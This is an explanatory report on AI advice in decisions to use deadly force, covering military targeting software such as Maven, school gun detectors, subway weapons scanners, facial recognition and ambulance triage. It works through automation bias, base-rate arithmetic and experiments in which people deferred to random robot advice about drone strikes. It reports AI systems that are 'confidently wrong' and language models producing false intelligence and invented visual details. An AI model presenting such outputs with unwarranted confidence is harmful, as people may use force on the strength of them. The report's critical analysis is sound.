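# AI advice in decisions to use deadly force: soldiers, police officers and paramedics

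## Where AI advice enters a decision to use force

A decision-support system is software that gives a person information, an alert or a recommendation but does not act. Armed forces have used such systems since the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), and the early ones used complex decision trees. Many newer ones learn patterns from data instead. They identify vehicles in satellite images, check school camera images for guns, estimate which emergency caller is sickest, and help to write intelligence reports. A soldier, police officer or dispatcher then decides what to do. Any output that favours one choice is a recommendation, even a bare label such as "enemy" or "gun".

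AI decision-support systems leave the decision to use force to a person, whereas autonomous weapons select and attack targets on their own. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish the two by how a mistake leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks unless something stops it, while the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. In practice, the distinction can be unclear. The US Patriot air-defence system, for example, has a manual mode, in which an operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does so by itself.

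### From sensor to act

Most of these decisions have five steps. Something is detected in the incoming data, it is identified, one response is recommended, a person approves or refuses the recommendation, and someone acts.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the military targeting steps that Maven puts on a single screen. Palantir builds Maven, the US Defense Department's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. Computer-vision models search live drone and satellite feeds and draw a yellow box around each potential target. Human analysts validate the labels. A user selects a target, and the software proposes aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, ranked by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result.

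More than one person takes part in a military decision to use force. US targeting doctrine from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) gives the commander's decision its own phase, and divides attacks on targets that turn up during an operation into the steps find, fix, track, target and engage. Positive identification, the requirement of reasonable certainty that a target is lawful, comes early in this sequence. Italy's reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016) places it in the "fix" step. An officer who later approves the strike may therefore be relying on a label that someone else accepted.

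It is harder to establish how long these people have. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reporting that in the 2026 war against Iran, Maven brought commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. According to CSIS, more than 1,000 targets were struck with Maven's help in the first 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds across the whole force, but many people worked in parallel, so the average doesn't show how long any one analyst had.

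An analyst can compare the box with the picture and call up other sources in the same interface. The US command for the Middle East fed 179 sources into Maven in 2024. Other things are harder to check. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, written by critics of the technology, describes a fictional attack in which an analyst has three minutes to confirm that a man is an enemy fighter. Part of the evidence is a machine translation from a dialect the analyst cannot read, and the duty translator is unavailable. A fictional case cannot show how often this happens, but it suggests testing any real system by whether the person using it could have discovered that the output was wrong in the time available.

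When gun-detection software is used to alert police, the person who checks the alert is not the officer who may shoot. In Maryland, Baltimore County Public Schools uses a product called Omnilert to search images from more than 7,000 cameras, according to the district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). When Omnilert flags a possible firearm, trained school safety staff validate or cancel the alert, and only validated alerts are supposed to reach the police. Omnilert's *Real-Time Human Verification* says reviewers see a full still image, a close-up of the detected gun, a video clip and a map, and can call the police with one tap. The time this takes depends on the arrangement, and ZeroEyes, a competing vendor, advertises verification by its own staff and notification in as little as three to five seconds.

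At 7:04 p.m. on October 20, 2025, Omnilert issued an alert at Kenwood High School, and the reviewers cancelled it within about two minutes. The principal missed the cancellation and reported the alert to the school's police officer at 7:17. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, and police drew their guns on a student who, The Baltimore Banner reported, had been holding a bag of chips. The reviewers had pictures and correctly cancelled the alert, but an officer at the scene can check mainly by looking, while at risk of being killed if the gun is real.

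Ambulance work involves no force, but a wrong choice can be as deadly, and researchers can test AI advice there in randomised trials. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at two Swedish dispatch centres of advice on triage, the ranking of patients by urgency when crews cannot treat them all at once. In each case, two or more patients with low-priority calls were waiting and one ambulance had come free. The dispatcher pressed a button, and the software marked the patient with the highest risk score, in red if the model's confidence was high and orange if it was low. The dispatcher could click to see the reasons, and talked to the nurses who had taken the calls before sending the ambulance. Nobody in the room could examine the patients, so they could check the advice only against the call records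 and the nurses' memory of the conversations.

A paramedic at the scene can examine the patient. But ambulance crews often have only minutes to choose between a specialised trauma or stroke centre and a local hospital, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Emergency Care*.

### Four kinds of output

An alert interrupts someone when something crosses a threshold. Its main benefit is speed. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviews a study in which software recognised cardiac arrest during emergency calls after a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 for the dispatchers. The drawback is false alarms. In a randomised trial of cardiac-arrest alerts, only 17.8% were correct. People also come to treat the lack of an alert as a sign that there is no danger.

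A label with a score attaches a number to an identification. What the number means depends on a cut-off that somebody chose, even though it looks like a measurement. The man in the Airwars story scores seven out of ten, and the system classes people as fighters from seven upwards. If the cut-off were eight, it would have classed him as a civilian. The Swedish researchers set their cut-off so that about half of the cases would be marked red. Red therefore meant that the model's confidence was higher than usual, but it did not correspond to a fixed probability that the model was right.

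Some systems rank patients, targets or weapons. One item always comes first, even if every item on the list is a mistake. Blanchard and Bruun point out that a system that prioritises targets also influences which ones the user sees and concentrates on.

A written assessment comes from a language model, software that learns from large amounts of text and generates new text in response to requests. A former official cited by CSIS says language models in Maven can help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop courses of action. This output is the hardest of the four to check. An analyst can compare a yellow box with the image under it, but a written paragraph may draw on dozens of sources, and the reader has to trace each claim back. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts a CNN report that US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of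 an "entirely false" intelligence report, which an analyst had produced with AI. Aircraft were already in the air when someone found the error. How the analyst used the AI is not public, so it is unclear which step failed. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always left out the uncertainty behind their sources, and that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

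### Errors, and how people respond to them

A false positive is a threat reported where there is none, such as the gun alert at Kenwood High School. A false negative is a real threat missed, as when a caller describes a patient in cardiac arrest as breathing normally and the software does not flag the arrest. Tuning a system to reduce one kind of error usually increases the other, and the consequences differ by setting. A false positive wastes a few minutes of attention in a dispatch centre, but in a targeting cell it can lead to a strike that kills a family.

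Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it fails to flag, instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to an error of commission, such as an analyst approving a box labelled "launcher" although the picture shows a water tanker, or an error of omission, such as a guard overlooking a rifle on the monitor because no alert sounded.

Overtrust means relying on a system more than its accuracy warrants, such as treating a detector that is right seven times in ten as if it were always right. UC Merced's *Study* (2024) describes experiments in which many volunteers deferred to a robot whose advice was random. Trusting a system too little can also be deadly. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress,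 rejected the identification.

Calibrated doubt, which means doubting advice as much as its measured error rate in the case at hand justifies, avoids both failings. If a detector errs on one image in fifty in daylight and one in four in heavy rain, its user should doubt it a little in daylight and much more in heavy rain. A user who distrusts every output equally will reject good ones.

### Why a human with the final word does not settle the matter

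All the arrangements above leave the last decision to a person. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* states that humans also remain legally responsible for decisions to use force under the law of war. But the power to override a recommendation protects nobody unless the person has some chance of noticing that the recommendation is wrong. Blanchard and Bruun warn that the human can become a "passive approver" of what the system proposes.

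Some problems arise before a decision reaches the person who approves it, because software may already have chosen the images, translated the messages and ordered the list. That person cannot respond to an alert that the software failed to issue. Even by reading carefully, they cannot tell that a record is years old if the screen does not show its date. Keating notes that outdated data was probably behind the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

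Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments in which people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A better system can still produce fewer errors overall, but the person reviewing its advice will be less watchful when it does make one. An agency therefore cannot count the software's accuracy and the reviewer's vigilance as independent safeguards.

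Training may help people reject wrong advice from an AI. In Kahn and colleagues' own experiment, participants sorted aircraft into friendly and enemy after advice from an AI or a human analyst. The researchers estimate that cadets at the US military academy at West Point followed the AI's advice 8.3% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 18.2% for civilians of similar age and education. The result is encouraging, but the cadets differed from the civilians in more than training, and no lives depended on the answers to a survey about wing shapes.

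Accurately identifying a target does not settle whether to strike it. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) explains that in British targeting practice, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser asks whether they should. A lawful strike on a correctly identified commander may still split a coalition or lose the cooperation of people living nearby. Summers also argues that AI now makes the judgement itself. That overstates the case for a system like Maven, in which a person validates the target and orders the strike, but the underlying worry is sound. Software that moves a user quickly from a box on a screen to a ranked set of weapons makes it easy to answer the legal question and skip the policy one.

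### The case for the advice

People misidentify targets and patients even without software. US studies have reported that ambulance crews and their triage rules miss more than 30% of severe trauma cases, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Emergency Care*. Military analysts can also miss civilians because they have too little time to review images. According to CSIS, some drones filmed around the clock during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and nobody reviewed the footage. A satellite company's technology chief estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which insists on human judgement in the use of force, accepts that well-designed and properly used decision support may help to avoid or reduce civilian harm.

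The Swedish trial offers direct evidence that advice can improve a human choice. With the software's mark on the screen, dispatchers sent the first ambulance to the sickest patient in 68.3% of cases, against 62.5% without it. The gain is modest and only just statistically significant. Spangler and colleagues judged sickness by the vital signs that crews later recorded, not by who survived. The public evidence for Maven covers speed and staffing, but not whether its users choose fewer wrong targets. CSIS writes that the system speeds up targeting without loss of rigour, and reports that in exercises about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

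Much of the disagreement is therefore about what an agency does with the time AI saves. Analysts who no longer spend their shift gathering data could use that time to look for civilians near the target, or to approve ten times as many targets.

### What a responsible official has to answer

- How often is an alert or label wrong in the place where people will use it, given how rare real threats are there?
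- How far will the advice move the person who receives it, including when it is wrong?
- How much weight does it deserve against that person's own judgement?
- What time, evidence and authority does the person need in order to disagree?
- What happened when armed forces worked from machine-recommended targets before 2026, and then in the war with Iran?
- What have police officers done on the strength of AI alerts?
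- Has advice helped paramedics and dispatchers to treat the right patient first?
- When the advice was wrong, who answers for the result?
- Which rules allow or limit the advice, and who can stop its use?
- For which decisions, if any, does the evidence support letting it in?

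## Working out how often a threat alert is wrong

Suppliers usually describe a detector by its accuracy in a test, but an officer who receives an alert needs to know the chance that this alert is true. A gun detector that classifies 99.9% of camera sightings correctly can still be wrong in nine out of ten of its alerts.

Three quantities determine the positive predictive value, which is the share of threat alerts that are correct. Sensitivity is the share of real threats that the system flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of all the cases it assesses that are real threats.

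### From accuracy to the chance that an alert is true

Suppose a school district's cameras record 100,000 sightings of people, and ten of those sightings are of someone carrying a gun. The detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On average, it flags 9.5 of the ten guns. It also flags 0.1% of the other 99,990 sightings, which makes about 100 false alerts. So about 9% of the alerts are true (9.5 out of roughly 109.5).

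Bayes' rule puts the same calculation into a formula:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))]

With the numbers above, this is (0.95 × 0.0001) ÷ [(0.95 × 0.0001) + (0.001 × 0.9999)] = 0.087.

Accuracy is a nearly useless measure of how well a system finds something rare. The supplier of this detector could truthfully advertise 99.9% accuracy, but software that never raised an alert would be 99.99% accurate, since its only mistakes would be missing the ten guns.

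An alert multiplies the odds of a gun by the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, which is 950 for this detector. This makes it quick to recalculate the odds when the base rate changes. Odds of 1 to 9,999 become about 1 to 10.5, and even odds become 950 to 1. The table shows results for the same detector in four settings, with base rates assumed for illustration.

| Setting | Base rate | Alerts that are correct | Chance of a gun when there is no alert |
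|---|---|---|---|
| School on an ordinary day | 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 1 in 200,000 |
| Street where guns are more common | 1 in 1,000 | 49% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Search area after a shooting | 1 in 100 | 91% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Firefight | 1 in 2 | 99.9% | 1 in 21 |

At the school, an alert is probably false, and people the detector does not flag are almost always unarmed. In the firefight, a soldier can trust an alert, but one in 21 people the detector does not flag is armed, so a soldier who has learned to relax when no alert sounds would be in serious danger.

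The firefight row is too optimistic. Smoke, distance and people taking cover would probably lower the sensitivity and raise the false-positive rate. A correct "gun" label also doesn't mean the person is an enemy, because friendly soldiers and some civilians carry guns.

The calculation depends on what counts as one case. Suppose a system with 7,000 cameras, like Baltimore County's, checked one image per camera per minute over a ten-hour day. That would be 4.2 million images, and a false-positive rate of 0.1% per image would produce 4,200 false alerts a day. Nobody can use a supplier's figure of 0.1% without knowing whether it is per image, per person or per day.

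Human review can make the alerts that reach the police much more reliable. Suppose that reviewers confirm 98% of the true alerts in the school example and cancel 95% of the false ones. About 9.3 true alerts and 5 false ones would then reach the police, and the chance that an alert is true would rise from 9% to 65%. This assumes that reviewers can spot the software's mistakes, but a blurred image may lead them to make the same ones.

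Other evidence also raises the odds that an alert is right, if it is independent of the alert. If a caller separately reports a gunman, the base rate in that building might rise to one in ten, and an alert would then be 99% likely to be right. At Kenwood High School, an officer could have taken the report that brought the police for a witness's account, but it came from the cancelled alert, so treating the two as separate evidence would have meant counting the same mistake twice.

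### What the New York scanners found

In the summer of 2024, New York police tested walk-through weapon scanners in the subway. The manufacturer, Evolv, advertises that its AI distinguishes weapons from harmless belongings. Police carried out 2,749 scans at 20 stations over 30 days, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. The scanners raised 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns.

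The police reported a false-positive rate of 4.29%, which is 118 divided by all 2,749 scans. A commentary published by Roosevelt House, a public policy institute at Hunter College in New York, divided the same 118 by the 130 alarms and reported a false-positive rate of 90%. Both calculations are correct, but the police figure describes a passenger's risk of a needless search. An officer who has just heard an alarm needs the commentary's figure, which is the share of alarms that were false. About 9% of the alarms led to a knife, and the police declined to say whether the knives were illegal or were tools that passengers may carry.

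The trial shows little about guns. If one passenger in 10,000 carried one, the expected number in 2,749 scans would be 0.27, so finding no guns is unsurprising. A statistical rule of thumb is that when something never happens in n trials, its true rate could still be as high as 3 divided by n, with 95% confidence. Here that is about one in 900. The published counts also leave out missed weapons, so they can't be used to calculate the scanners' sensitivity. They also can't show whether the scanners deterred anyone, which was the mayor's stated aim.

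A longer trial of Evolv's scanners, at Jacobi Medical Center in the Bronx in 2022, produced worse results. Hell Gate's *NYC Has Tried AI Weapons Scanners Before* (2024) reports that 194,000 people passed through in seven months and set off just over 50,000 alarms. About 43,800 were false. Another 7,027 were for law enforcement officers, presumably carrying their service weapons. Only 295 alarms led to a weapon or other potential threat on anyone else. Of these, 24 were for guns, or about one in every 2,100 alarms overall.

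The alarms set off by police officers show why an agency should define a threat before it counts correct alarms. The scanner correctly detected metal weapons on those officers. Counting these alarms as successes would raise the share of correct alarms from under 1% to about 14%, although none of them gave the hospital useful information.

The scanners gave false alarms for about 4% of people in the subway and 23% of people at the hospital who weren't armed police. Part of the difference may come from the scanners' sensitivity setting, which users can adjust. The setting used at Jacobi is unknown.

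Making a weapons scanner more sensitive reduces the number of missed weapons but increases false alarms. According to the FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, an Evolv scanner at a US school failed to detect a seven-inch knife that was used to stab a student in October 2022. School officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, which led to a 50% false alarm rate. The FTC's announcement doesn't specify whether half of the people scanned set off false alarms or half of the alarms were false. How many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more knife depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

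### When rare threats still produce reliable alerts

Most alerts can be correct even when the base rate is low, provided the false-positive rate is much lower still. Police facial recognition in London is an example. Cameras compare passing faces with a watchlist of wanted people, and officers check each match before acting. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 21 deployments in January 2026. The cameras recorded about 307,000 faces and raised 200 alerts, of which two were false. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would have produced about 300 false alerts.

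A trial at London railway stations had a similarly low false-positive rate but produced no correct alerts. The British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces and got one alert, which was false, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The group called the figures "laughable", but there were probably no correct alerts because almost nobody on the watchlist walked past. The list covered only people linked to serious offences such as robbery and sexual assault, according to Transport for London.

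South West Londoner reports that the false alert rate for facial recognition in London also fell, from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* gives the police figure of 0.0003%. The 0.56% is consistent with a share of alerts and the 0.0003% with a share of faces scanned, so a reader who mistook one for the other would be wrong by a factor of almost 2,000.

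A system can also have a good average and still work worse for one group. The BBC reports that eight of the ten false alerts involved people from black ethnic backgrounds. The police replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. It's difficult to measure a difference between groups precisely from ten errors, but eight out of ten is enough reason to keep counting errors by group.

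### Errors that a test score hides

Bayes' rule gives the right answer only if the sensitivity and false-positive rate measured in testing still hold in use, and often they don't. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, published in 2021, describes an experimental program for recognising missiles. Its developers had trained it on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. When they gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right only about 25% of the time.

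Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, but new products still fail on ordinary objects. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that a school switched off a system because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns. The school was one of several that had agreed to help train the system. This is a sensible way to find such errors, as long as nobody sends armed officers in response to the alerts.

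The Air Force program's confidence scores were even more worrying than its errors. Major General Daniel Simpson said it was 90% confident while being right 25% of the time, and called it "confidently wrong". Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the program is right, so about 90% of the outputs scored at 90% should be correct. Testers can check this by sorting outputs into score bands, such as 80% to 90%, and counting the correct ones in each.

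A score that was well calibrated in a test can be badly wrong when the base rate changes. If half of the images in a supplier's test contain a gun, an alert from the detector in the school example would be right 99.9% of the time, and the supplier could honestly display "99.9%" beside it. At the school, an alert with the same score would be right about 9% of the time. Officers should ask where a score was calibrated before they treat it as a probability.

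Outdated records cause errors that no image test can detect. Software may correctly find a building but match it to a file that describes how the building was used years ago. The Decoder reports that the US military missed a note identifying one of its targets in Iran as a school. If testers take their correct answers from the same old database, they will score the mistake as correct. Some targeting experts have suggested automatic comparison with public maps, which could at least alert a person to a contradiction.

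### Plausible text and inconsistent answers

Language models can produce false statements and unworkable plans that read as well as good ones. In the US Air Force's DASH-2 exercise, staff and AI tools each planned how to strike a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. The staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to a Breaking Defense story that ThreatBeat reposted. Not all of the AI's plans would have worked. The AI saves time only if someone can find its bad plans faster than they could have written good ones.

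In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, the Air Force's Luke Cropsey favours limiting AI to uses where operators still have a good intuition for what the result should look like. That would exclude some of the most tempting uses, such as summarising more reports than any analyst could read.

The best models now make few mistakes on any single question, but they are less reliable when they have to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would be right on all four tries at every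 variant in a group, and the five averaged 86%.

Some of this drop occurs because sixteen tries give a model more chances to fail. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all sixteen right only about 60% of the time. The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions, which also makes a mistake harder to catch by asking again. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries.

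A second model is not a fully independent check either. In one group of four variants about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while the other three caused few errors. An agency that runs two models on the same drone image may therefore get the same wrong answer from both.

Vision caused 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning helped much less with images than with text. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency score fell by 42 points in mathematics but only 3 in vision. Partly hidden or overlapping objects were a recurring problem, which matters when a rifle is under a coat. Another test, *HumanSightBench* (2026), also found consistent failures on visual tasks that people find easy. In *StateSight* (2026), which tests spatial understanding, the largest group of errors came from misreading the image,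 and a few answers included invented visual details.

The wording of an AI's answer gives little warning that the answer is wrong. Kelly and colleagues examined wrong answers and found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of them, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers did not count doubts in correct answers, so hedged answers may be no more likely to be wrong than others.

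These results don't give an error rate for gun detectors or targeting software. The researchers chose questions that had already caused some model to fail, and they tested general-purpose models without tools. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, getting 91% of the original questions in the groups right, less than the best models got on a single try. For an agency, the results are a reason to test the same scene many times, with small changes, before relying on a score from one pass.

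### What to demand before use

An agency needs enough information to calculate the positive predictive value for itself, with its own base rate. Before any alert reaches an armed officer, it should obtain the following from the supplier or from a trial on its own premises:

- **Raw counts.** The supplier should state how many real threats and harmless cases the test included, how many of each the system flagged, and what counted as one case. Finding 19 of 20 guns is a sensitivity of 95%, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%. A clean record can be equally weak evidence. Biometric Update reports a British facial recognition trial with no false alerts among about 7,500 faces. By the rule of thumb above, the true rate could still be 0.04%, or 1,200 false alerts among three million faces.
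- **Results at the setting the agency will use.** A supplier must not quote the sensitivity from one setting and the false-positive rate from another. The FTC's proposed settlement would bar Evolv from misrepresenting its detection accuracy, its false alarm rates or its test results.
- **A local trial that sends nobody out.** Staff log the alerts without passing them to police. Because real guns are rare, testers also carry replicas past the cameras at known times, in the dark, in rain and partly hidden, and repeat each pass. Police and nearby schools need to know about this in advance.
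- **A calibration table.** For each band of confidence scores, it shows how many outputs were right in local conditions and how common threats were in that sample.
- **Sources and dates.** The screen should show the age of every record behind a recommendation. Generated text should link each claim to the document that supports it.
- **Notice of every change.** A software update, a new camera or a different threshold can alter the error rates, so the agency should be able to repeat the test and cancel the contract if the system fails.
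- **A public log.** The Metropolitan Police's records are a useful model, because they list the threshold, faces seen, true and false alerts and arrests for each deployment. They don't count the wanted people whom the cameras missed, so an agency that copies the format should add regular tests with known cases.

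## How far AI advice changes a decision to kill

In experiments with simulated weapons, the effect of AI advice has ranged from none that researchers could detect to the reversal of two-thirds of decisions. Much of the difference seems to depend on how sure people were before they received the advice and whether they could check it themselves.

### Two experiments with random advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest effects. Participants played the operator of an armed drone that flew to 12 destinations. At each one, they saw eight aerial photographs of buildings, shown back to back for 650 milliseconds each. Four were marked with a tick, meaning enemies, and four with a tilde, meaning civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried.

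The participant chose "enemy" or "civilian" and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A robot then gave its view, and the participant chose and rated again. The robot stated again whether it agreed, and the participant either fired a missile or withdrew. Participants did not learn whether any of their choices were right.

The robot gave random advice, agreeing with the participant in half of the trials and disagreeing in the other half, whatever the photograph had shown. It had introduced itself as programmed to process such images, but had also told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. To make participants care about the outcome, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also explained that any enemies left alive would harm civilians, so refusing to fire was not a safe choice.

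The first experiment took place in a laboratory, where students met either a life-sized robot or a projection of it. The participants in the second were American adults recruited online.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Reversed it when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Reversed it when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
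| Reversed the decision about the missile when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final identification correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

People almost never changed their answer when the robot agreed, so second thoughts alone cannot explain the reversals.

The fall in accuracy applies only to trials in which the robot disagreed. In the other trials, people kept nearly all their first answers, so the loss over the whole task was about half as large, roughly 9 and 12 percentage points. UC Merced's summary gives a fall in final choices from about 70% correct to about 50% without specifying that it covers only the trials with disagreement.

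The robot's agreement also affected people, though less visibly. When it agreed and they kept their answer, their confidence rose by about 16 points in both experiments, although the agreement was random and gave them no information. When it disagreed and they kept their answer, their confidence fell by eight or nine points. Among those who switched to the robot's answer, average confidence changed little, from 49 to 48 in the first experiment and from 50 to 54 in the second, so many of them followed the robot while still in doubt. After a mistaken strike, an operator's sincere statement that they had been sure is therefore weak evidence that the target looked clear, because their confidence may have come from the software.

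Making the robot more humanlike had little effect. The physical robot and its projection were equally persuasive. In the second experiment, people reversed 67.9% of their identifications when a talking humanoid disagreed, 68.9% when a talking machine without a face did, and 65.1% when the same machine showed its verdicts in a text box. An agency that replaced a friendly avatar with plain text would therefore prevent very few of these reversals.

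### Checking the accuracy figures

A simple calculation shows how well people chose which answers to give up. If reversals had nothing to do with whether the first answer was right, then:

final accuracy = (first accuracy × share kept) + ((1 − first accuracy) × share reversed)

This is about 46% for the first experiment, from (0.721 × 0.417) + (0.279 × 0.583), and about 45% for the second, from (0.650 × 0.327) + (0.350 × 0.673).

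The observed figure in the first experiment was 53.8%, so people did better than they would have by switching blindly. Their memory gave them some protection, but to produce that figure they must still have reversed about 53% of their right answers, along with about 72% of their wrong ones.

The second experiment is harder to understand. Its figure of 41.3% is below the 45% expected if people switched regardless of whether their first answer was right, which implies that they gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones (about 70% against 62%). Yet Holbrook and colleagues report that people who had been right were less likely to reverse. The simplest way for both to be true is if first answers were right more than 75% of the time in the trials where the robot disagreed, compared with 65% overall. But the advice was random, and chance is very unlikely to produce that gap over some 2,500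 such trials. The article does not explain the discrepancy. Anyone who needs the 41.3% can recompute it from the public data, but the reversal rates are safer to quote.

The participants may have had reason to trust the robot. In the second experiment they rated their own ability at the task at 2.85 out of 5 and the robot's at 3.78. Someone who believes they are guessing should expect even a perfect adviser to disagree with them half the time, as this robot did. A participant who knew that they were right 72% of the time could have expected a robot with 95% accuracy to disagree in three or four of the 12 trials. Six disagreements would be a little suspicious, but chance would produce six or more about one time in eight. The participants' mistake was to assume at the start that a machine programmed for the task would be good at it. Only a measured error rate could have corrected that assumption,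 because the 12 trials could not easily do so.

### Does the advice push people towards killing?

The reversal rates include people who first identified civilians and then fired, as well as people who first identified enemies and then withdrew. The robot recommended both kinds of change, but in both experiments people who had first identified enemies were more likely to reverse. For the decision about the missile, the statistical models imply that their odds of reversal were roughly twice as high.

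Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action, which may also make advice to withdraw easier to accept. The experiments show that AI advice can lead a person to fire on a building they had thought was full of civilians, but they do not support the claim that it makes people generally more willing to kill.

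Advice can also make people accept more civilian deaths as a matter of principle. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had spent three months working with an adviser in a simulated command centre. The adviser was a robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. Each cadet then considered an imaginary war in which saving every civilian would result in six million deaths in total and saving every soldier would result in four million, with three compromises in between.

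After the cadets made a first choice, their adviser recommended in writing the option with the fewest deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians. Thirty of the 62 changed their choice, and the typical cadet moved one step towards accepting more civilian deaths. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 changed again. By the end, about a third of the cadets were more protective of civilians than at the start, and only one was less protective. Robot and human advisers had almost the same effect, with 20 of 41 cadets changing their first choice after advice from a robot and 10 of 21 after advice from a human.

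The advice to protect civilians always came second, so the experiment can't show which recommendation was more persuasive. No group chose three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers only because they were asked again. Still, the result shows that a single written recommendation can raise or lower the amount of harm to civilians that officers in training consider acceptable, though the change may not last after the next recommendation.

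Whether a real system pushes its users towards or away from force depends mostly on which recommendations it issues. Holbrook's robot gave the labels "enemy" and "civilian" equally often. A gun detector reports only guns, and a target list contains only what the software has classed as a target. Suppose that 40% of people give in to wrong advice to fire and 70% to wrong advice to hold fire. A system that gave both kinds of advice equally often would then prevent more attacks than it caused, but one that only advised firing would push its users only towards force, however reluctant they were. A dispatcher who sends an officer to look for a gunman also pushes that officer only towards force.

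Holbrook's experiments could not measure whether people overlook threats that a system fails to flag, because every participant had to identify the target before receiving the robot's advice. The aircraft-identification experiments described below could not measure this either.

### Would soldiers do the same?

Holbrook's participants were students and paid volunteers, and the researchers state that their task does not resemble military procedures for identifying targets. Participants had to decide from memory after the evidence had disappeared, whereas an analyst watching drone video can replay it. The researchers also used pilot tests to set the difficulty so that people would feel neither sure nor lost. People in that position have little evidence to weigh against an adviser's opinion, so the reversal rates show what can happen under considerable doubt but are a poor estimate of how often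 people would reverse their decisions on an ordinary shift.

The experiments also had no human adviser, so they can't show whether people deferred because the adviser was a machine or would have deferred to anyone who disagreed with them.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) made that comparison with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants sorted aircraft by the shapes of their wings and tails, the same task that West Point cadets later did. They had seven or ten seconds for each picture, and part of the aircraft was hidden. They then heard from an adviser, who was right or wrong at random. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing.

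People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure isn't directly comparable to Holbrook's much higher ones, because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with the person. Random advice disagrees with a person about half the time, so if people changed their answer only when the adviser disagreed, they did so in about 46% of those rounds.

The human analyst was more persuasive than the AI when both were described as well tested, but the AI was more persuasive when both were described as still in testing. People apparently expect even a program that is still in testing to be better than an analyst at the same stage. People therefore defer this much to human advisers as well as to machines, and an agency that replaced the software with a junior colleague might see similar deference.

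Members of the public were also bad at the task. Even in practice rounds without a time limit, they got an average of only 2.65 aircraft out of five right, barely better than guessing. Many of these changes did not reduce accuracy, because people who are guessing do no worse by following advice.

West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the civilians in Kahn and colleagues' comparison. The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft, scoring 77% in practice compared with the civilians' 52%, but the gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers allowed for practice scores.

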